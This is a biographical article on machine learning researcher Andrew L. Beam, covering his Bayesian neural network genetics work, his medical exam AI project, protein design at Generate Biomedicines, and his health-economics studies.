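# Andrew L. Beam: a career from Bayesian neural networks to NEJM AI

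## Engineering, statistics and a doctorate on Bayesian neural networks, to 2014

Andrew L. Beam is a machine learning researcher who has worked on genetics, medical AI, protein design and automated science. He earned a doctorate in bioinformatics at North Carolina State University in 2014 and became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Medical School that year, working with Isaac Kohane, a specialist in biomedical informatics. In 2018 he joined the company that became Generate Biomedicines as its founding head of machine learning, and on 1 July 2019 he started as an assistant professor of epidemiology at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. While on the faculty he co-founded NEJM AI, a journal on medical AI from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. In 2024 he went on leave to become chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a company that pairs AI models with automated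 laboratories, a job he still holds. Harvard Medical School's *Andrew Beam* page also lists him as deputy editor of NEJM AI, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Andrew Beam* profile lists him as an adjunct associate professor there.

### From circuits to statistics

Beam earned three bachelor's degrees at NC State, in computer science, computer engineering and electrical engineering. As an intern at the chip maker Qualcomm, he checked circuit designs for the Snapdragon phone processor. In *Can AI Accelerate Science?* (2025), an episode of NEJM AI Grand Rounds, the podcast he normally co-hosts, Beam recalled expecting to stay in that line of work or become a network engineer. He dropped those plans because of the undergraduate AI course, which used Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook and covered topics from puzzles about consciousness to search algorithms and theorem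 proving.

The professor who taught the course advised him to learn probability and statistics properly before going further. Beam told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health in 2019 that he got this advice around 2007 or 2008 and was still grateful for it. He stayed at NC State for a master's degree in statistics while doing research at the US Environmental Protection Agency in nearby Durham.

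Beam was drawn to medicine partly because he had whooping cough as a child. It was a textbook case, but the pediatrician had never seen the disease and diagnosed a sinus infection. Beam concluded that doctors rely too heavily on what they have seen recently, a weakness he did not expect computers to share. On the podcast in 2025, he recalled thinking by about 2010 that computers would inevitably become better than people at diagnosis, though this was much easier to believe in 2025 than in 2010.

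His doctoral work was narrower. His dissertation, *Understanding the Genetic Etiology of Complex Phenotypes using Bayesian Neural Networks*, was about finding the genes behind a disease when those genes act in combination. Beam defended it on 1 May 2014. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist who had come to NC State from MIT and knew Kohane, chaired the committee. Its members included Alison Motsinger-Reif, an NC State statistician who had already written on neural networks in genetics. She and Doyle co-wrote the main papers.

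### Why interacting genes are hard to find

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position in the genome where people differ by a single letter. A genetic association study looks for variants that are more common in people with a disease (cases) than in people without it (controls), usually testing one SNP at a time. Testing SNPs individually can miss epistasis, an interaction in which the effect of one variant depends on another. For example, a variant might raise the risk of a disease only in people who also carry a particular variant on a different chromosome. Around the time of Beam's doctorate, many geneticists suspected, though others doubted, that epistasis explained part of the "missing heritability", the gap between how strongly a disease runs in families and how much of that the known variants account for.

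Checking for interactions means checking combinations of SNPs. A study of 1,000 SNPs has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and a study of a million SNPs, an ordinary size by 2014, has about half a trillion.

Significance testing multiplies the work. One popular method, multifactor dimensionality reduction, searches every combination of a chosen size for the one that best separates cases from controls. To test whether chance could produce a score that good, a researcher shuffles the case and control labels, repeats the whole search, and does this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one. With 1,000 SNPs, the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so the researcher needs at least 20,000 shuffles. Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014), in *Bayesian neural networks for detecting epistasis in genetic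 association studies*, timed one run at about a minute, so a single dataset would take roughly two weeks.

The other main rival is Bayesian Epistasis Association Mapping, or BEAM, a program Zhang and Liu published in 2007. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Andrew Beam. It sorts SNPs at random into groups (acting alone, acting together, irrelevant) and gradually settles on the more likely groupings. It needs no shuffling, but the recommended number of steps grows with the square of the number of SNPs.

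### A network that can switch off its inputs

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units whose connection weights a computer learns from data. In *Neural networks for modeling gene-gene interactions in association studies*, Günther, Wawro and Bammann (2009) had already fitted networks with up to five hidden units (the units between input and output) to simulated pairs of disease genes. In most of the situations they tested, the networks captured the underlying pattern better than logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. But a flexible network easily fits noise, and its weights do not readily show what a geneticist wants to know, which is which SNPs mattered.

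Beam's solution was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so it can represent uncertainty. Radford Neal had developed most of the methods in the 1990s. Beam and his co-authors applied them to association studies, added a significance test and made them fast enough to use.

The network itself is small. Each of its five hidden units takes a weighted sum of a person's SNPs and passes the result through an S-shaped curve:

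h = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Here the x's are the person's genotypes, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The output layer turns the five h values into a probability that the person is a case. The curve lets the network model interactions between SNPs. A change in one SNP moves h a lot where the curve is steep but barely moves it where the curve is flat. The other SNPs determine where on the curve a person sits, so the effect of one SNP can depend on the rest without anyone listing the interacting pairs.

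The model also needs a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Beam and colleagues used one of Neal's, called automatic relevance determination. Each SNP has five weights, one for each hidden unit, and all five share a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a variance specific to that SNP. A small variance keeps all five near zero, which in effect removes the SNP from the model. The variance has its own prior, an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters 5 and 2, whose mean is 2 / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

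At each round the program redraws the variance from a distribution with mean (2 + S/2) / 6.5, where S is the sum of the squares of the five current weights. If the weights are close to zero, the mean is about 0.31, and a variance that small pulls them more strongly toward zero. If each weight is around 2, S is 20 and the mean rises to about 1.85, so the weights can stay large.

The test needs a baseline, which is the variance expected for a SNP that has no effect. The preprint, Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle's *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014), derives one by assuming that the weights of an irrelevant SNP follow the prior. Then S averages 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the formula gives (2 + 1.25) / 6.5 = 0.5, the starting value. The expected variance of an irrelevant SNP therefore stays at 0.5, and the program can compare each SNP's variance with that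 figure without shuffling any labels. The derivation is an approximation, as the authors acknowledge, because the data also affect the weights of irrelevant SNPs.

### Sampling on graphics chips

No usable formula exists for the distribution over some 5,000 weights, so the program has to draw samples from it. The simplest approach is a random walk, which repeatedly proposes a random step and accepts or rejects it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method from physics, treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. The slope of the log-probability pushes the particle towards more plausible weights, and the particle's momentum carries it a long way before the accept-or-reject decision. Each small "leapfrog" move updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step and the momentum by another half. Beam and colleagues made 15 such moves per proposal.

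The number of steps needed for a nearly independent sample grows as d^(5/4) with this method and as d² with a random walk, where d is the number of parameters. For 5,000 weights, that is roughly 42,000 steps compared with 25 million, ignoring constant factors. However, every move requires calculating the slope with respect to every weight.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has hundreds or thousands of small cores that carry out the same operation on many pieces of data at once, but it handles step-by-step work poorly. In *Fast Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Using GPU Computing*, Beam, Ghosh and Doyle (2014) rewrote the most time-consuming calculations as operations on large matrices, which a GPU handles well. They also kept the data in the GPU's own memory for the whole run, since moving it in and out can take more time than the GPU saves. On large problems the GPU was 50 to 100 times faster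 than an ordinary processor, and it was slower only on some of the smallest problems.

They also tried a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a regression model rather than a neural network. Drawing 100 samples took just under four minutes and gave 92.0% accuracy on unseen images. A fast conventional package, glmnet, took about two and a half to seven hours and reached 92.0% to 92.6%. Their method ran on a GPU and glmnet on ordinary processors, and they acknowledge that conventional methods could be sped up in the same way.

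The genetics preprint puts the gain at up to 150 times for large problems and describes its program as, to the authors' knowledge, the first Bayesian neural network on a GPU. Beam wrote the GPU routines and the formulas for the slopes by hand, and had to revise them whenever the model changed. General-purpose software soon made this work unnecessary. *Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2017) reported that the Edward package ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a GPU 35 times faster than the established Stan package did on one ordinary processor, and as fast as handwritten code.

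The distribution over a network's weights has many separate peaks, and the genetics sampler could get stuck on one. To help it move between peaks, Beam and colleagues multiplied the acceptance probability by a "temperature", which they set at 5,000 in the main simulations. Taken literally, this means the sampler always accepts a proposal that would otherwise have had more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of acceptance. Beam and colleagues conceded that the samples no longer came from the exact distribution, but considered this acceptable if the method still picked out the right SNPs. The resulting probabilities are probably better for ranking SNPs than as calibrated odds, which weakens the main attraction of a Bayesian method.

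### Results on simulated patients

The main experiment used 6,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, 1,000 controls and 1,000 SNPs, two of which affected the disease. A method succeeded on a dataset only if it flagged both SNPs. The network took about three minutes per dataset.

When the risks from the two SNPs added together, the network outperformed both the Zhang–Liu program and a standard one-SNP-at-a-time chi-square test at every setting. When risk rose only in people carrying the rarer variant at both SNPs, the network performed best in 17 of 20 combinations of effect size and variant frequency. In the third, more strongly epistatic pattern, the Zhang–Liu program did better than the network at the smallest effect size and equally well at the other three.

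All three methods found almost nothing in that third pattern when both variants of each SNP were equally common. The paper's risk table suggests this is because, at that frequency, every genotype at one SNP has the same risk when averaged over the other SNP, so neither SNP has a visible effect on its own. The network should have had its clearest advantage in this case, but it did not when tested among 1,000 SNPs.

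The network did much better at detecting pure interaction in a smaller search. The authors generated another 1,200 datasets with only 50 SNPs each, few enough to make shuffling practical. The two disease SNPs in these datasets had almost no separate effects. The Zhang–Liu program found both SNPs in fewer than 25% of the datasets at every setting. The network far outperformed it and beat boosted decision trees in all but two of 12 scenarios. Multifactor dimensionality reduction did well throughout, and the authors called it very competitive but objected that it was slow.

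The false positive rates complicate these comparisons. The network wrongly flagged about 0.005 of the irrelevant SNPs in the first experiment and 0.06 in the purely epistatic one, rates the authors considered properly controlled. But 0.005 of 998 irrelevant SNPs is about five false alarms per dataset, against two real targets. The Zhang–Liu program and the chi-square test had to meet a Bonferroni threshold, which is meant to keep the chance of any false alarm in a dataset to about 5%. Some of the network's extra power may therefore reflect a looser standard. The paper shows how the network's hits and false alarms trade off at other cut-offs, but doesn't show this for the other methods.

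### Tuberculosis and the 2015 follow-up

The only real data in the 2014 paper came from a tuberculosis study with about 60,000 SNPs and 105 people. Quality checks left 16,925 SNPs and 104 people, whom the authors divided into groups with active disease and latent infection. The run took about 20 hours. The top SNP had only a 0.524 probability of exceeding the baseline, and the fifth had 0.498. The SNP that ranked second in an earlier analysis of the same data came 31st.

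All five leading SNPs lay within 10 to 50 million DNA letters of places that another study had linked to tuberculosis. That is weak support, since a human chromosome is only about 50 to 250 million letters long. Beam and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was too small to settle which SNPs were truly linked to tuberculosis, and offered the analysis mainly to show that the method could handle the volume of data. The method would still be slow with a million SNPs. They expected each round to take about an hour, so the same 1,100 rounds would take more than six weeks.

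The follow-up paper, *An investigation of gene-gene interactions in dose-response studies with Bayesian nonparametrics* (Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle, 2015), applied the network to drug response instead of disease. It compared the network with multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), a classical method that tests for the separate effect of each SNP across several drug doses. MANOVA did slightly better at some settings when effects were additive, and the network did better at most settings when an interaction was added. Surprisingly, MANOVA still often found the two SNPs when they acted only through an interaction.

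The authors traced this to their simulation, in which the response depended on the product of the numbers of rarer variants a person carried at two SNPs. If people carry an average of 0.6 copies of the rarer variant at the first SNP, each copy at the second shifts the average response by 0.6 times the interaction effect. The second SNP therefore appears to have an effect of its own, although the simulation included none. MANOVA also took about five seconds per dataset, compared with a minute for the network.

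Beam and colleagues therefore recommended first running a quick screen for SNPs with separate effects, then using the network to analyse those that passed. They tried this on cells from 520 people exposed to etoposide, a cancer drug. The screen cut about 2.5 million SNPs to 41 in roughly an hour, and the network analysed those in ten minutes. Its top SNP lay in a gene that other researchers had linked to a brain cancer, but had a probability of only 0.20. The seven most important variables were all laboratory and cell-growth conditions. They also warned that the sampler needed several pilot runs to find settings that worked.

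The two-stage plan is sensible if interacting SNPs usually have some individual effect too, as they did in the 2015 simulations. The screen would remove a pair with no individual effects, like those deliberately simulated in the 2014 paper, before the network could analyze it.

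## Postdoctoral work with Isaac Kohane and the medical licensing exam, 2014 to 2018

Towards the end of his doctorate, Beam asked Jon Doyle who was doing the most advanced work on AI in medicine, and Doyle told him to talk to Kohane. Beam visited Kohane at Harvard Medical School's Center for Biomedical Informatics, which later became a full department, and joined his group in 2014. Biomedical informatics is the study of how to collect, organise and use biological and medical data with computers, in anything from hospital record systems to programs that help doctors diagnose patients.

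On NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Beam recalled telling Kohane on his first day that the group needed more GPUs because neural networks were going to change almost everything. Kohane replied that he had trained neural networks in 2000 and asked what was different now. Beam answered that a single GPU had more computing power than the national laboratories had in the early 2000s. The comparison was loose, but it persuaded Kohane. The group also had a large insurance database, which Beam later used to study the price of 17-OHPC, a drug given to prevent repeat preterm birth.

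On the podcast, Beam gave two arguments for his long-held belief that computers would overtake doctors at diagnosis. First, if thinking is an entirely physical process, computers can in principle reproduce it. Second, unlike brains, computers can keep getting bigger, don't get tired, can read the whole internet and have perfect recall. The first argument supports the possibility of machine diagnosis but not a timeline, and Beam said he had no date in mind. The second is strongest for failures like the missed diagnosis of his own whooping cough, where the knowledge existed but the doctor in the room didn't have it. It is weaker where nobody knows the answer or the crucial fact is missing from the patient's record.

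He had also watched his wife, Kristyn Beam, go through medical training. She later became a neonatologist and a research collaborator. Beam told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health in 2019 that he had assumed most medical decisions were based on evidence and that doctors had state-of-the-art tools. He came to think that many hospital decisions lacked solid evidence and that technology often got in doctors' way.

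### Cheap image reading and the incentive to cheat

In late 2016, Google researchers, including Varun Gulshan and Lily Peng, reported in the medical journal JAMA that a neural network could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. They trained it on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors, and tested it on 9,963 new ones, 7.8% of which showed disease serious enough for a referral. At the setting meant to limit false alarms, the network caught 90.3% of those cases and correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest. For every 1,000 photographs, it caught about 70 of 78 cases and raised about 18 false alarms.

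Beam and Kohane's *Translating Artificial Intelligence Into Clinical Care* (2016) was one of three commentaries that JAMA published with the study. Much of its case for optimism was about cost. Training a network is expensive, but a trained one can process about 3,000 images a second, or almost 260 million a day, on a GPU that costs about $1,000. According to medwireNews, Tien Yin Wong and Neil Bressler estimated in another of the commentaries that screening everyone in the United States who needs it would take 32 million retinal images a year. At Beam and Kohane's rate, one GPU would process them in about three hours.

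That calculation leaves out most of the cost of screening, since clinics still have to photograph the eyes and treat the disease they find. The Incidental Economist's *Screening by artificial intelligence and future health care* predicted that cheap screening would probably raise total health spending, because it would find more people who need expensive treatment.

Beam and Kohane were careful about what the study meant for medicine as a whole. They wrote that AI had a "50-year history of promising to revolutionize medicine and failing to do so" and called themselves "cautiously optimistic" that this time would be different. That December, after a trip to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Beam blogged that AI was taking over the world, "except maybe in healthcare" (Harvard DBMI, *Research Fellow Reports on NIPS, the "Burning Man" of ML*). Adoption has since grown a great deal.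 City Journal reported in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 1,200 AI systems, up from about 40 a decade earlier, and that most of them help doctors read scans. It also reported that precise estimates of the benefits are hard to find.

In April 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, the first system allowed to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. The same month, Beam and three co-authors warned in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) that people might deliberately fool such systems. One way is to use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of a mole, where a change too small for a person to see can switch the diagnosis from cancerous to non-cancerous.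 Beam and his co-authors showed that such attacks worked on models from three areas of medicine, all built to resemble the best systems of the time.

They argued that people would have a financial motive to manipulate medical algorithms. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to diagnostic codes, and some providers already "upcode", or pick the codes that pay the most. Insurers often require a particular test result before they pay, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation too. A provider or insurer who could secretly influence that algorithm could then affect where billions of dollars went. Drug companies would face a similar temptation if regulators let algorithms judge the scans from clinical trials.

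Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the argument in Science, in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. Beam was again a co-author, and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had joined the group. They treated the problem as one of health policy as well as engineering, and suggested that regulators check how well a device resists such attacks before approving it. The experiments had shown that the models were vulnerable, but the fraud was a forecast that depended on insurers and regulators handing decisions to algorithms. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where Zittrain worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had yet to have much impact outside research. Upcoding makes the forecast more believable, because it shows that some providers already adjust what they submit to suit the payment rules.

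### Training a network for Step 1

Beam's most ambitious project as a postdoc was to build a neural network that could pass USMLE Step 1, the first part of the United States medical licensing examination. Step 1 is a multiple-choice exam on the science behind medicine, which students traditionally take after their second year. Beam joked that he chose it through a complete lack of imagination, because Kristyn Beam had recently passed it and he would have a computer do the same.

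He made a more serious case in a 2017 talk at GTC, a conference run by the GPU maker Nvidia, where he proposed Step 1 as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. Many researchers wanted computers to produce a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. But data for this task are hard to get, and the lists are hard to grade because doctors disagree about what belongs on them. Step 1 questions each have one clearly correct answer, many human scores are available for comparison, and practice questions can serve as training data.

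The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, funded the project and gave Beam its Pioneer Award for his work on medical AI. According to Harvard Medical School, the project aimed first to match a second-year medical student and eventually to diagnose as well as a fourth-year student, who can reason through clinical cases. Beam's profile at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists the training material as 4.3 million articles, 50,000 pages of reference works, 15,000 flash cards, dozens of textbooks and 20,000 multiple-choice questions.

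Beam told Pesheva and Menting (2019), in *One Giant Step*, that the team started with basic science textbooks, moved on to the scientific literature and more specialised material, and only then added test preparation. He said that if the network began with the exam questions, everything would look random to it. The magazine corrected an early version of the article that said the system would sit the next year's exam. Live questions were not available for this kind of research, so the team planned to use old questions and others from test-prep companies.

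The models were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers known as its state, which it updates after every word:

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers representing the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word and hₜ is the new state. W and U are tables of learned weights, b is a set of constants and f is a function that keeps the numbers within bounds. The network uses the same weights at every word, so it can handle a question of any length. In this simple network, details from early in a text tend to fade. Beam used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which has extra learned controls over how much of the old state to keep. These help it retain a fact from the first line of a question, such as the patient's age, until the end.

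Because the state changes with each word, the team could read off the probability of every diagnosis at any point in a case. One of their standard demonstrations was Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects young children. The case began with a one-year-old who had a four-day fever, which fits many childhood infections. When the words "strawberry tongue" appeared (a red, bumpy tongue typical of the disease), the probability of Kawasaki disease jumped and the others fell. Beam also liked to test the models on whooping cough, and even small networks with little training data got it right. Both were textbook cases, in which a few distinctive words nearly determine the diagnosis.

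The exam as a whole was harder. Beam recalled in 2025 that the networks got "40-ish percent" of the questions right, which he believed was among the strongest results at the time. Step 1 questions typically have about five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and a student needs roughly 60% to pass.

In public, Beam presented the project as a way to help doctors. He told Pesheva and Menting that the aim was "MD enhanced by AI" and that a system that could answer general medical questions could be valuable in places with few doctors. Kohane told Harvard Medical School that there would always be a need for physicians as people who understand both medicine and the complexity of human life. Both statements are consistent with Beam's private belief about diagnosis, since diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

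### How general models overtook the project

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It can learn medicine this way without any instruction specific to medicine, because its training text includes case reports, textbooks and discussions of symptoms. It will predict the words after "the most likely diagnosis is" more accurately if it has learned which diseases go with which symptoms. With enough text and a large enough network, the model can answer exam questions. Beam said that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 more or less solved his problem "outta the box".

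He called this one of his first encounters with the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation end up beating methods built on human expertise. Beam's networks were not a classic example of what Sutton was criticising, because they learned from data rather than following rules written by doctors. But their task and training data were narrow. Beam had thought of answering medical exam questions as a fairly general problem, but predicting the next token turned out to be a more general one that included it. He concluded that it was best to work on the most general form of a problem.

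Beam had expected things to go differently. His Harvard profile describes a plan to extend deep learning models with "explicit forms of symbolic reasoning", meaning step-by-step operations on defined concepts, and with other unfashionable methods. The models that later passed the exam didn't need a separate component for this. Beam probably could not have acted on that lesson in 2017, because his group had only a few GPUs, tiny by later standards, and could not have trained a model on the scale of GPT-3 even if it had picked the right problem.

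The leading models now score nearly the same on medical exam questions. MedQA is a widely used set of USMLE-style questions. In April 2026, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) listed OpenAI's o1, by then well over a year old, first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI, which tests AI models, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have so little room left to improve.

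General models also do better than products made for doctors. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which Gemini answered 97.4% of licensing exam questions correctly. Two specialist tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. This fits Beam's reading of the bitter lesson, though the exam measures only some of what doctors want from a reference tool.

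### What an exam score can show

In February 2025 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer called for researchers to stop relying on these tests. Their article, *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, appeared in NEJM AI, where Kohane and Beam were both editors by then. They argued that exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases and cover only a few kinds of clinical task. The questions also reflect physicians' knowledge and neglect that of nurses and other staff.

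Raji told Science News, in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, that exam scores had raised expectations and that people were now trying these systems "on real patients". Only 5% of the evaluations in one review had used real patient data, and few had tested tasks such as writing prescriptions or summarising conversations. Raji wants researchers to build tests from records of how hospitals use the systems, and hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they have.

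Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) put the objection in terms from psychology in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A licensing exam can work as a shortcut for assessing people, because a student who has learned that much medicine has usually also learned to talk to patients and notice when something is wrong. A language model can have the knowledge without those skills. Raji also co-wrote this paper, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

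Beam's position is closer to the critics' than his enthusiasm for the benchmark might suggest. He described passing Step 1 as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for being a doctor. On that view, a low score is much more informative than a high one. The exam was a useful measure of progress in 2017, when his networks were getting 40%, but it can't show whether models that now score above 95% are ready for a clinic. Beam and the critics mainly disagree about the feature he liked most, the single correct answer. It makes grading easy but removes the uncertainty that doctors have to deal with, which is much of what the critics want to test.

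A perfect score can also be misleading. OpenEvidence announced in 2025 that its system had scored 100% on the USMLE, but its tool scored 89.6% in the Nature Medicine study, though the questions, and possibly the version of the tool, were different. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asked whether people would have taken a poor score as a sign of weakness or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative.

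The Nature Medicine study gives the critics some support. On exam questions, OpenEvidence was about 8 percentage points behind the best general model. In open-ended conversations designed to resemble real ones with patients and clinicians, the gap was about 25 points (62.6% against 88.0%). Among the general models, Gemini was first on the exam, but GPT led in the conversations by almost 9 points.

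## Generate Biomedicines and the Harvard Chan faculty post, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Beam was choosing between a faculty job at Harvard and a start-up from Flagship Pioneering, a venture capital firm that creates its own companies. He had been consulting for Flagship on using machine learning to design protein drugs, and the firm had decided to fund the idea. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he credited Raj Manrai, a fellow postdoc who became his podcast co-host, with asking why he couldn't do both. Beam put off the Harvard job for a year to be the start-up's founding head of machine learning, then stayed on one day a week for about four years.

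The company is now called Generate Biomedicines. Flagship Pioneering gives its companies serial numbers before naming them, so its page on Beam lists the company as "FL56" and his Harvard profile lists it as "VL56". Generate Biosciences was another early name. Sources also differ on Beam's title. Lila Sciences' *Andrew Beam, PhD* page calls him a co-founder of Generate. But in 2022, Generate published an article by Beam, Molly Gibson and Gevorg Grigoryan that listed Gibson and Grigoryan as co-founders and Beam as founding head of machine learning. Beam used the same title on the podcast, so it is the safer one to use.

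### Generating proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, which is far too many to search by trial and error.

Beam, Gibson and Grigoryan (2022), in *Extracting the Hidden Principles of Biology with Machine Learning*, argued that people don't need to work out biology's principles themselves. They compared biology with electronics, where engineers could build the transistor only after physicists had worked out how electrons move. Biology may be too complicated for people to do the same, but a neural network could infer its principles from data, such as the huge number of known protein sequences. They called proteins with entirely new, purpose-built functions "inevitable" once biologists had found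 these principles. The comparison is a little generous, because a network's "principles" are millions of weights that nobody can read, unlike the rules a physicist can write down for electrons, though this may not matter to a company that wants to develop drugs.

The clearest public example of the approach is Chroma, a model described in Nature in *Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model* (Ingraham, Baranov and colleagues, 2023). Beam is one of the paper's 26 authors. Chroma is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to the structure of a real protein in small steps until only a crumpled, random chain remains. A neural network learns to predict the original structure from the noisy one. To make a new protein, the program starts with a random chain and removes a little noise at a time. This produces a backbone,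 and a second network then picks amino acids that should fold into it.

Ingraham and colleagues used noise that keeps neighbouring amino acids connected and the whole chain about as compact as a real protein. Image generators usually add noise to each pixel independently, but doing the same to a protein would break the chain.

Users can also ask for particular properties. If x is a structure and y is a requirement, such as a certain symmetry, Bayes' rule gives

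slope of log p(x | y) = slope of log p(x) + slope of log p(y | x)

Chroma supplies the first term on the right, which pushes the structure towards realistic proteins. The second term pushes it towards the requirement and can come from a separate formula or network, so nobody has to retrain Chroma for each new request. As a stress test, the team generated proteins shaped like letters and numerals. Requests in plain English worked only occasionally, mostly for common types of protein.

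The team made 310 of the designs in the laboratory, without first discarding those that structure-prediction software rated unlikely to fold. In the first batch of 172, every protein scored above a negative control on a test of whether bacteria could produce it in soluble form. Beating the control was weak evidence of solubility, because a second method found soluble protein for 19 of the 20 top scorers but none of the 20 lowest. The team purified ten designs for closer study, and counting only those as successes gives a rate of about 3%. Crystal structures of two of them matched the designs to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom.

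These experiments tested whether the proteins folded but not whether they had a useful function. Chroma's main strength was probably scale, since it could generate a complex of more than 3,000 amino acids on one GPU in a few minutes. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, still rates it well suited to proteins of over 600 amino acids, but notes that it loses structural detail that atom-by-atom models keep.

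Generate went public in 2026. According to the company, the offering raised about $400 million, adding to the more than $750 million it had raised before, and five of its molecules are at the clinical stage. In 2025 Beam counted two drugs in trials and called them the most important validation of the technology. They show that it can produce real drug candidates, and the trials are meant to test whether those candidates help patients.

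### Predictions and decisions

Beam joined Harvard's epidemiology department in 2019, an unusual choice for someone who mainly wanted to work on AI. He explained on the podcast that before GPT-3, progress from training networks on labelled examples seemed to have stalled, and researchers were looking for the next approach. He thought it might involve causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of an action. The department had two leading experts on it, James Robins and Miguel Hernán.

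In a 2019 interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Beam argued that nearly all machine learning produces predictions, while "what doctors often want are decisions". His example came from neonatal intensive care, where a doctor considering whether to take out a baby's breathing tube might ask, "If I extubate this baby, what will happen?"

Suppose a network learns from hospital records that babies without a breathing tube nearly always do well. This pattern may be an excellent predictor, but doctors take the tube out when a baby is already strong enough to breathe without it, so the pattern is little help in judging what would happen if they took it out of a weaker baby. The network has learned how outcomes differ between babies whom doctors treated differently, but the doctor needs to know how the outcome would differ for the same baby with and without the tube. Learning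 that takes an experiment, or assumptions about why doctors acted as they did, and more records of the same kind can't replace either.

Beam was right that this limits what a model can learn from records alone. His point was less accurate as a guess about where AI would go next, since the next big advances came from training much larger models on text.

Beam set up his group for computer scientists who cared about clinical problems. He gave new doctoral students a well-defined first project and a looser theme for their second, and expected them to find their own question for the third.

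### The price of 17-OHPC

The group's best-known applied work began with the insurance database in Kohane's group. The database covered about 40 million Americans over eight years, and Beam had planned to use machine learning on it to predict everything he could. Instead, he spent about a year finding out what was wrong with the data and which questions he could answer with them. A specialist in high-risk pregnancy at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, then suggested a question that didn't need machine learning.

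About one in ten American babies is born preterm, meaning before 37 weeks. In 2003 a government-funded trial found that weekly injections of 17-OHPC made another preterm birth less likely in women who had already had one. The drug was cheap when pharmacies compounded it, or mixed it to order. In 2011 the FDA approved a branded version, Makena, whose manufacturer got seven years of exclusive marketing rights and charged far more. The specialist wanted to know how much the switch to Makena was costing. She also told Beam that doctors disagreed about whether the drug worked.

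Beam, Kohane and two colleagues answered the first question in 2017 in JAMA Internal Medicine. Healio's *Branded progestin drug costs significantly more than original formulation* (2017) reported that they compared 540 pregnancies treated with Makena with 3,481 treated with the compounded drug. The average cost per pregnancy was $10,917 for Makena and $206 for the compounded drug, a 53-fold difference. Preterm birth rates were 23.9% with Makena and 25.2% with the compounded drug, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating the roughly 133,000 eligible women each year would cost more than $1.4 billion with Makena and $27.5 million with the compounded drug.

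Beam told Harvard Medical School that uncontrollable drug prices were a major reason American healthcare was so expensive, and that regulators had the power to change this and should "acquire the will to do so" (Medical Xpress' *Pre-packaged brand version of compounded medication to prevent preterm births* (2017)). The lead author, Inbar Fried, had salary support from the insurer Aetna, which obviously stood to gain from cheaper drugs. Still, the price gap between the brand and compounded versions is so large that it is hard to see how Aetna's support could have changed the conclusion.

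The study compared two versions of the same drug, so it couldn't show whether either was better than no treatment. The paper assumed the drug worked, stating that it "has been proven effective".

### Emulating a trial

The FDA had approved Makena on condition that the manufacturer run a second, larger trial, called PROLONG. Beam's group used insurance records to try to determine whether the drug prevents recurrent preterm birth. *Effectiveness of 17-OHP for Prevention of Recurrent Preterm Birth* (Hakim, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, which first appeared online in December 2021. Joe Hakim was one of Beam's students, and Beam and Blair Wylie, a pregnancy specialist at Beth Israel, were the senior co-authors.

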